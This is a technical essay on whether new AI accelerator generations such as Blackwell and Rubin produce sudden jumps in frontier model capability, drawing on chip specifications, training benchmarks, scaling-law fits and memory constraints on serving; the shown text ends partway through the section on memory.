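# Hardware generations and frontier capability jumps: do new AI chips produce sudden gains in model quality?

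## What the claim says and how to test it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. NVIDIA releases a new hardware generation, a family of chips with a common architecture, roughly every two years. Ampere came out in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026.

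Some forecasters and investors expect a new generation of AI chips to cause a jump in the ability of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Others expect it only to continue an existing trend. Settling the dispute requires defining what counts as a jump, and that takes some knowledge of what the chips do.

### Training a model and serving it

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens. After each batch, software measures the prediction error, called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Some of the loss can never be removed because language is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls as the developer adds parameters, data and computation.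 In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOPs used to train it. A single H100, the main Hopper chip, would need about 3,000 years at peak speed to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOPs. Developers therefore split the work over many thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. The fastest links connect a small group of chips, called the scale-up domain, so that they can work almost as one. This domain has eight chips in most Hopper servers and 72 in a Blackwell NVL72 rack. A slower scale-out network connects these groups into a cluster.

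No cluster delivers the speed on the chips' specification sheets. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that training uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, put it at 20 to 70 per cent. Faults cause further losses by reducing goodput, the share of a cluster's time that yields lasting training progress rather than being lost to breakdowns, restarts and discarded work.

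Serving a model, also called inference, means running the finished model for its users. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the accelerator. The arithmetic units are often idle while the data arrive. HBM must also hold a KV cache for every conversation in progress, which stores intermediate results so that the chip does not have to process the whole text again at each step. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the unused parameters still take up memory. Serving speed also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

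### What changes from one generation to the next

Much of the gain in speed has come from using fewer bits to represent each number, which allows faster but less precise arithmetic. According to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), Ampere added the 16-bit format BF16, which became the standard for training. Hopper then added 8-bit formats (FP8), and Blackwell added 4-bit formats (FP4).

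The table gives each chip's dense speed in petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second. Chipmakers also advertise sparse speeds, often twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in its calculations. Shipment dates are approximate.

| Chip (family) | Volume shipments | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6–2.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s |
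| H100 (Hopper) | late 2022 | 0.99 | 2 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| B200 / GB200 (Blackwell) | early 2025 | 2.25 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 5 | 10 | 192 / 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | second half of 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

The B200 speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The BF16 and FP8 entries for the GB200 and GB300 racks are per-chip speeds, calculated by halving NVIDIA's sparse totals and dividing by the 72 chips in each rack.

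The size of the improvement between hardware generations depends on which specification is compared. BF16 speed rises 2.5 times from H100 to GB200, but a developer who can also move from FP8 to FP4 gets a fivefold increase. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that GB300 has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds as GB200; only FP4 speed and memory improve. Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 speed of GB200 but only 1.6 times its BF16 speed. Announced figures can also change. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a figure of 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, "5x that of Blackwell GB200", and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA now labels the 50 petaFLOP/s figure as sparse, which makes the dense ratio 3.5, and lists the bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s.

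What counts as one "chip" also changes between generations. According to the technology site Wccftech, a Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon and draws up to 1,200 watts, compared with one piece and 700 watts for Hopper. BF16 speed per piece of silicon therefore rose by only about a quarter. In Epoch AI's data up to 2023, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four. With Blackwell, however, memory grew about as fast as BF16 speed.

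Google and Amazon release AI chips on different schedules from NVIDIA's, which matters here because a developer using TPUs does not get a new generation when NVIDIA's customers do. Google began using its first TPU in 2015, two years before NVIDIA built dedicated matrix units into its GPUs. TPU v4 followed in 2021, v5p at the end of 2023, Trillium in late 2024 and Ironwood in late 2025. Amazon made the first Trainium available to customers in 2022, Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025.

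### Three claims under one name

People who say that new chips produce leaps in AI may mean different things. The strongest version of the claim is that every chip generation produces a discontinuity, a gain well above what the earlier trend predicts for its date. If that were true, progress would look like a staircase, flat in the years between generations.

According to the narrower claim about Blackwell, most hardware generations only make computing cheaper, but Blackwell also removed a specific bottleneck. Proponents usually identify this as the small size of the scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by fast links. Hopper domains had eight chips, so developers who wanted a much larger model had to spread it across the slow network between domains. A Blackwell rack connects 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of pooled memory, which is enough to hold the same model. If developers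 already knew how to build such models but had held off because of this limit, the new racks would produce a sudden gain in capability.

According to the steady-trend claim, new chip generations are only one of several inputs to model quality. Developers continuously buy chips, run old and new ones side by side, and improve their methods, so capability rises steadily even though chip specifications jump with each generation. The historical record gives this claim some initial support. Epoch AI attributed the past decade's advances in large part to bigger training runs, made possible by more spending and more chips, and gave hardware performance "a modest role".

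NVIDIA's own advertising fits the steady-trend claim most easily. The company projects that Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model of a given size in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 needs, and will serve tokens at a tenth of the cost. Both projections describe lower costs for the same model. Developers get a better model only if they spend the savings on one, and the dispute is over whether that improvement comes suddenly or gradually.

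### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity can be measured in months of progress. Let S be a new model's score on some scale of capability, P the score that the earlier trend predicts for its release date, and r the slope of that trend in points per month. Then

J = (S − P) / r

is the number of months by which the model runs ahead of schedule. To take invented numbers, suppose the best models stood at 100 points in January and had been gaining one point a month. For November the trend predicts 110. A model that comes out in November with 118 points has J = (118 − 110) / 1 = 8 months.

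The number of months a model is ahead of schedule depends on the slope of the trend as well as the gap in points. On its capability index, described below, Epoch AI measured a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for earlier models. An eight-point surplus therefore equals about seven months of progress at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower. Epoch's fit also gives an idea of how large J must be before it deserves attention. The 90 per cent prediction interval for June 2026 reached about five points above the trend line, so ordinary scatter could put a model four months ahead of schedule.

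This definition adapts one from the forecasting group AI Impacts, whose *Discontinuous progress investigation* searched the history of technology for abrupt advances, partly as a guide to what AI might do. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts how many years of past progress a new record represents and subtracts the years that passed. In its example, a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year jumps to 800 with a new invention. The jump from 600 to 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The formula above gives the same answer, (800 − 610) / 2 = 95. The methods differ only in where they place the trend line. AI Impacts starts it from the last record, while a line fitted through many models is less affected by one weak or strong predecessor.

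The thresholds differ far more. AI Impacts reported discontinuities equal to ten or more years of progress and called those above a hundred years large. Even at the slower of Epoch's two rates, ten years of progress would be 60 points on the index. Only 36 points separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026. No AI model could plausibly pass such a test, and the forecasters who expect a leap from new chips don't mean one that large, so it is more sensible to set the threshold in months.

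Two of AI Impacts' precautions apply here too. The group reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because points can be expected to miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. It also waited for a second surprise in a row before accepting that a faster trend had begun. J alone does not distinguish a faster trend from a jump. If the slope rises from 6 points a year to 14 and stays there, a model released a year later sits eight points above the old line and scores J = 16 months, although no single release stood out from its neighbours. Removing a one-off bottleneck should raise the level of the line, whereas a lasting change in slope requires a continuing cause.

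### The scale and its weak points

All of this presupposes a scale on which one can subtract scores. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, serve badly, since the best models soon reach the top of each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

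Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. With α_b = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it should score 88 per cent.

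A computer estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, which are not observed directly, by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Every value is re-estimated when a new result is added, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again.

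A single score cannot capture every difference between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also train for particular tests. For the question of jumps, the spacing of the scores is a more serious problem. Epoch holds that the scale is linear, so that ten points mean the same amount of improvement at 100 as at 140. The evidence for this is thin, because the distance between two scores depends on the choice of a logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent as equal to a rise from 73 to 88. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and space the models differently. That would hardly change the order of the models, but it could put a bend in the trend line or remove one.

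The choice of benchmarks can also make progress appear to accelerate. If test-makers turn to multi-step problems in mathematics and programming just as developers begin to train for them, the index will climb faster even if ability across all kinds of work rises steadily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this worry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability with the arrival of reasoning models, and all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, built from an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated histories of steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of them on average.

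The objection weakens claims about long-run acceleration more than it weakens J. J divides a gap in points by a slope in points per month, so stretching the whole scale leaves it unchanged. J is distorted only if the scale is stretched in one period and not in the next, as when many new benchmarks are added at once. Comparisons between models released within the same few months and tested on much the same benchmarks are even less affected.

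### Evidence that would tell the claims apart

The timing of jumps can help distinguish the claims. After a chip ships in volume, developers must install it, get their software to run well on it, train for months, and test the result before release. If the every-generation claim is right, jumps should follow Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell by several months to more than a year, with slower progress between them. If the Blackwell claim is right, only one jump should appear, in late 2025 or 2026. If the steady-trend claim is right, large values of J should be scattered across the calendar.

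But timing alone is weak evidence that a chip caused a gain. Thirteen models in succession took the lead on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks, so a new record will closely follow any chip launch. A launch can also coincide with another cause of progress. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, before Blackwell shipped in volume. If they had appeared a year later, the faster trend that followed would have looked much like an effect of the new chip.

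Developers that use other chips can serve as a control group. If Blackwell caused a jump by removing a bottleneck, models trained on it should improve more than models that Google trained on TPUs in the same months, and a developer whose chips never had the bottleneck should already have had an advantage. If every developer's progress speeds up at the same time, the cause is more likely something that spreads between companies, such as a training method. The comparison is imperfect because several developers mix chip families and few disclose which chips trained which model.

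The remaining test asks how large the gain is at equal training compute. Ho and colleagues describe capability as

C = k log F + a

where F is training compute, k the return on multiplying it, and a everything that makes a given amount of compute go further, above all better algorithms and data. A chip that merely supplies more operations for the same money raises F, and the model moves along a known curve. A chip that lets developers build a kind of model they could not build before should raise a as well: its models should beat older ones trained with the same number of FLOPs. That extra gain is what the Blackwell claim needs and the steady-trend claim can do without.

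Algorithms improve even without new hardware, so a rises every year. Ho and colleagues estimate the rise at about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier as a whole gained 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Any chip effect has to be distinguished from this uncertain yearly rise. Outsiders can also usually only estimate the training compute of frontier models, so they could establish only a large chip effect with any confidence.

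## Faster arithmetic: from chip speed to lower loss and higher capability

A new chip can improve a model by doing more arithmetic in the same training time. The benefit depends on how much the chip actually speeds up training and how much the model gains from the extra compute.

### Where the speed comes from

Chip designers can speed up arithmetic by fitting more transistors on each piece of silicon, putting more silicon in each package, supplying more power, or using fewer bits per number. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. A Blackwell package has 208 billion across two pieces, so each piece has only 30 per cent more than an H100. Each piece is also faster by a roughly similar amount, about 25 per cent in BF16, and having two of them makes the package 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

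Blackwell also draws up to 1.7 times as much power as Hopper, so its BF16 speed per watt rose only about 1.5 times. Speed per watt matters more than speed per chip to a developer whose data centre has a fixed supply of electricity. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell, and its BF16 speed is also 1.6 times Blackwell's. Its 3.5-fold gain in FP8 speed must therefore come mainly from a design that favours low-precision arithmetic.

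Smaller number formats have supplied some of the largest gains in chip speed. On the chips in Epoch AI's data up to 2023, 16-bit arithmetic ran on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit integer arithmetic about 13 times as fast. At the usual rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, a 13-fold gain would take more than eight years. Part of the difference comes from circuits that designers added for the smaller formats. This source of speed will run out, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

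A smaller number format speeds up only part of each training step. If the multiplications that benefit take up 60 per cent of the time and now run twice as fast, the step still takes 70 per cent as long as before, an overall speedup of about 1.4 times. On the B200, an 8-bit format has up to twice the peak speed of BF16. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* reports that switching to this format and adding a better communication library sped up the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, by at most 41 per cent.

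### Advertised and measured gains

The standard test of training speed is *MLPerf Training*, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. The target is the same for every chip, so a faster chip produces an equally good model sooner.

The table compares gains in peak speed, calculated from the specifications, with NVIDIA's comparisons of MLPerf results. All are gains per chip.

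| Comparison | Results published | Gain in peak speed | Measured gain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | November 2024 | 2.3 (BF16 or FP8) | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| H100 to GB200 | November 2025 | 2.5 (FP8 on both); 5 (FP8 to FP4) | up to 3.2 (FP8 to FP4) |
| GB200 to GB300 | June 2026 | 1 (FP8); 1.5 (FP4) | up to 1.6 |
| GB300 to Rubin | November 2026 | 1.6 (BF16); 3.5 (FP8); 2.3 (FP4) | 1.4 to 2 |

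In the first Blackwell results, NVIDIA reported twice the speed of the H100 in pretraining GPT-3, but only 1.4 times on an older language benchmark. A year later, GB200 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.2 times as fast as Hopper, using FP4 where Hopper used FP8. NVIDIA also found that switching from FP8 to FP4 made GB200 up to 1.4 times as fast. Dividing 3.2 by 1.4 leaves a speedup of about 2.3 times from everything else, close to the 2.5-fold gain in peak FP8 speed.

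GB200 also costs more to rent than the H100. By NVIDIA's figures, a developer with a fixed budget gets almost twice as much performance from GB200 at public rental prices, even with the help of FP4.

The measured gain of 1.6 from the step to GB300 exceeds the gain in peak speed. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes the measured gain to larger memory and a higher power limit as well as faster FP4 arithmetic. More power lets a chip run closer to its peak speed, and more memory reduces the time it spends exchanging data with other chips. Software improvements may also have contributed, since at least one of the GB200 results in NVIDIA's comparison came from the previous round of tests.

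Rubin's largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin chips reached the target in 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes (NVIDIA, 2026). The speedup was only 1.4x on the one reinforcement learning benchmark. These are first results, and Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, expects further gains from software.

NVIDIA chose these comparisons, and "up to" figures describe the best case. The runs also last minutes, while a frontier training run lasts months and has breakdowns that such short tests hardly capture. Even so, the best gains from one chip family to the next are between twofold and a little over threefold, well short of the advertised fivefold increases.

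### Faster software on the same chips

Chips keep getting faster after developers install them, because engineers learn to use them better. NVIDIA measured H100s training GPT-3 1.3 times as fast in November 2024 as in June 2023. GB300 improved more quickly. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports that its speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1.088 petaFLOP/s per chip in November 2025 to 1.648 in June 2026. Software alone produced this 1.5-fold gain in seven months, and it is about as large as the best measured gain from replacing GB200 with GB300.

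NVIDIA broke down the last three months of this rise, from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s, by source. Engineers stopped using the CPU to control each training step and merged operations so that fewer intermediate results moved to and from memory. Together these changes gained about 8 per cent. Overlapping communication with arithmetic gained another 8 per cent, a faster routine for assigning tokens to experts 5 per cent, and a more even division of work among the chips 4 per cent. The four gains multiply to a factor of about 1.27, which accounts for the whole increase.

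Those figures are for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's own training library. Two open-source frameworks started out much slower on the same GB300 hardware. NVIDIA reported a sixfold gain for TorchTitan and a nearly tenfold gain for JAX. JAX reached 1,025 teraFLOP/s, so it must have started at little more than 100, about 2 per cent of the chip's FP8 peak. A developer whose software is not ready for a new chip may at first gain very little from it.

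Comparisons between chips can also include software gains. NVIDIA said GB300 delivered about three times the throughput of GB200, comparing 1,648 teraFLOP/s with 606 in earlier GB200 tests. With Megatron Core on both chips, however, GB200 has reached 1,048 teraFLOP/s and GB300 has reached 1,233, or 18 per cent more.

All this spreads the effect of a new chip over time. Early users get part of the speedup when the hardware arrives and the rest over the following months, while software improvements also make their older chips faster.

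### From compute to loss

Extra compute lowers a model's loss along a fairly predictable curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

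Training compute F is approximately 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

With F fixed, a developer who wants more parameters must accept fewer tokens. To find the best balance, replace D in the formula with F/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

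αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a slightly larger model would lower the first term by exactly as much as the loss of tokens would raise the second. The equation also keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion, so both must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Suppose the best N grows as F^p. Then D grows as F^(1−p), because N times D is proportional to F. The terms shrink at the same rate only if αp = β(1 − p), which means p = β/(α + β). The reducible loss therefore follows

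L − E ∝ F^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154.

With an exponent this small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Multiplying compute by 2.5, the gain in BF16 speed from H100 to GB200, cuts reducible loss by 13 per cent (2.5^(−0.154) = 0.87). Cutting it by a third takes 14 times the compute, and halving it takes about 90 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With 2.5 times the compute, its total loss would have been about 0.03 lower, a drop of less than 2 per cent.

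### How reliable the curve is

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit using the results of 240 training runs recovered from a published graph. The original formula fitted these data poorly, and one of its developers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, raise γ to about 0.178. On this estimate, 2.5 times the compute cuts reducible loss by 15 per cent instead of 13, and 14 times the compute cuts it by 38 per cent instead of 33.

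The correction also changes the best use of extra compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with 2.5 times the compute should therefore make both the model and its training data about 1.6 times as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the ratio implies, because a smaller model costs less to serve.

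Some studies give an exponent near 0.05 rather than 0.154. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes the difference to the quantity being fitted, which is the total loss for the smaller exponent and only the reducible part for the larger one. The paper also cites a successful forecast of this kind, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

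Recent work supports the general shape of the curve but suggests caution about distant forecasts. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that power laws hold even for models of a few million parameters, provided researchers tune the training carefully. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a revised formula, found that on one set of training runs, the original formula's errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a small error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the increase in compute. A single chip generation is a small step on this scale, so its predicted effect is less uncertain than a forecast for a model with a thousand times the compute.

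Shortages of good data could make the gain smaller. *InfoLaw* (2026) studied training on texts of mixed quality, including repeated ones, and fitted its formula to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. When extrapolated to 7 billion, the usual scaling law predicted lower losses than the models achieved. A developer who must reuse text would get less than a 13 per cent cut from the same new chips.

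### The same compute from older chips

The formula has no term for the type of chip. At equal precision, the loss depends on the number of operations and on how the developer divides them between parameters and data. If 100,000 GB200s can train a model to a certain loss in three months, 250,000 H100s at the same utilisation can produce the same model in that time. The H100s would draw about 175 megawatts at full power, compared with 120 for the GB200s, and would take up more space. Keeping that many chips supplied with data would also be harder.

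Lower precision complicates the equivalence a little, since an FP4 operation carries less information than an FP8 one and can make training unstable. MLPerf limits this problem by requiring training runs to reach the same final quality in any format. NVIDIA also used its version of FP4 to pretrain the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is evidence that the format can work for larger models. Where FP4 training works, it acts like a further increase in compute.

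A different architecture can shift the scaling curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change with training conditions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits a separate curve to each model family. Faster arithmetic alone leaves a developer on the same curve, and a chip would have to shift it largely through its memory and links.

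The effect of speed alone can be roughly expressed in months of progress. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. Better algorithms and data account for about 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.25 for growth in training compute. As an illustration, if training compute grew fourfold a year, a sudden 2.5-fold increase would equal about eight months of compute growth. It would add 0.17 units, or three to four months of progress at the overall rate. Uncertainty about algorithms widens that range to between less than one month and more than six.

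Even this estimate overstates the jump, because it assumes that the developer replaces every chip at once and treats the whole speed gain as an addition to the earlier trend. That trend already includes the effect of previous chips. Hopper had 3.2 times the BF16 speed of Ampere, which was a larger gain than Blackwell's over Hopper.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a smooth fall could hide a sudden gain in a particular ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many apparent examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice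 exam in 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing up to about 10^22 FLOPs of training compute, but did clearly better at a few times 10^23. If important abilities have such thresholds, a faster chip might push a model across one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring method, which can make steady improvement on single tokens look like a sudden new skill. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time will answer correctly in 11 per cent of cases. At 90 per cent per token it succeeds in 35 per cent of cases, and at 95 per cent it succeeds in 60 per cent.

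When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth. Using larger test sets, they also found that some small models that had appeared to score zero occasionally answered correctly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than nine in ten of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first.

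All-or-nothing scoring can make a curve steep, but one chip generation moves a model only a short way along it. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so if x is the total loss over a whole answer, the chance of getting every token right is e^(−x). Suppose x falls at the same rate as reducible loss. Then 2.5 times the compute reduces x to 0.87x and raises the score from e^(−x) to e^(−0.87x). The largest gain, whatever the length of the answer, is about five percentage points, from 34 to 39 per cent when x is about 1.1. With 14 times the compute, the largest gain is 15 points. These figures are only a guide, because some skills may well improve faster than text prediction in general.

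The sharpest jumps on published graphs often occur between models trained with very different amounts of compute. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 and 175 billion parameters and learned from the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 13 times the compute. Matching that increase would take nearly three successive 2.5-fold gains in speed. A developer who trained several models of intermediate size might have seen a gradual rise.

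Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle the dispute. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) also found thresholds that remained when scoring was continuous. On some tasks, their models did no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. These thresholds may be real, but a developer can reach the required loss with any chips that supply enough compute.

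Once a model does better than chance, its progress is often predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to benchmark accuracy for training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error below three percentage points. No recent chip generation has brought a speed gain that large. But the fit left out runs less than five points above chance, so it cannot predict when a new ability will first appear.

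A threshold could still coincide with a new chip generation, but only if the best existing models were just below it and a developer used the new chips for a large, sudden increase in training compute. If the previous model used 10^26 FLOPs and an ability appears at 2 × 10^26, a run with 2.5 times the compute will cross the threshold. A rival with more of the old chips could cross it at the same time. If compute instead grew steadily at fourfold a year, the frontier would reach the threshold in six months anyway.

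An average over many benchmarks would mostly hide such an event. If one of 38 benchmarks leaps by 40 percentage points while the others follow their trends, the average rises by only about one extra point. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces the effect in another way, because its formula gives each benchmark its own steepness. A rise from 12 to 88 per cent requires four units of capability on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, but only one unit on a benchmark with a steepness of 4. The statistical fit can therefore attribute a sharp rise to the benchmark's steepness and record only a modest improvement in the model.

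The index would show a clear jump only if many tasks had thresholds at nearly the same level of compute. Even tasks that depend on a shared skill, such as carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake, would tend to have thresholds at different levels, because a ten-step task becomes feasible at a lower level of reliability than a hundred-step task.

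## Memory: how large a model the hardware can run at an acceptable cost

Faster arithmetic improves models along a known curve, but more memory could make it practical to run models that were previously too slow or too expensive. Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who writes on the forum LessWrong, has built the most detailed case for a jump on this possibility. Nesov argues that the amount of HBM in one scale-up domain limited model size in the Hopper years, and that the Blackwell NVL72 rack increased that amount more than tenfold in a single step.

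### Reading memory to produce a token

To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights (the stored values of its parameters) and the conversation's KV cache. Batching lets them read the weights once for many conversations, but they must still read a separate cache for each one.

In Dwarkesh's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), the chip designer Reiner Pope gives the time per token for a batch of B conversations as the longer of these two times:

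t_arithmetic = B × N_active / F

t_memory = (N_total + B × L × k) / M

N_active is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and F is the number of parameters the chips can process per second. N_total is the size of all the weights in bytes, L is the average conversation length in tokens, k is the KV cache size in bytes per token, and M is the memory bandwidth. In a mixture of experts, the conversations in a large batch use different experts, so the chips read nearly all of the weights.

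Dividing t_memory by B gives the memory time per token produced, (N_total/B + L × k)/M. A larger batch shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Once the caches take up as much memory as the weights, increasing the batch further can at most halve the memory time per token. This leads to Nesov's rule of thumb that a model is efficient to serve if its weights fill no more than half of the available HBM.

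The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, 328 for Qwen-2.5 72B and only 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version. A 50,000-token conversation therefore needs about 26, 16 or 3.5 GB respectively, compared with an H100's total memory of 80 GB.

### How much memory each domain has

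The table multiplies the memory per chip in the makers' specifications by the number of chips in a domain.

| Scale-up domain | Chips | HBM per chip | HBM per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB |
| H200 server | 8 | 141 GB | 1.1 TB |
| B200 server | 8 | 180–192 GB | 1.4–1.5 TB |
| Trainium 2 Ultra | 64 | 96 GB | 6 TB |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) pod | 256 | 32 GB | 8 TB |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 186 GB | 13.4 TB |
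| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood), small pod | 256 | 192 GB | 49 TB |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood), full pod | 9,216 | 192 GB | 1,770 TB |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack (planned) | 144 | 768–1,024 GB | 110–147 TB |

Nesov's figures in *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) match these, except that the GB200 rack is rounded up to 14 TB. The last row is uncertain. NVIDIA first planned 1 TB of memory for each Rubin Ultra chip, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* reports that the company is scaling this down. Nesov now assumes 110 TB per rack.

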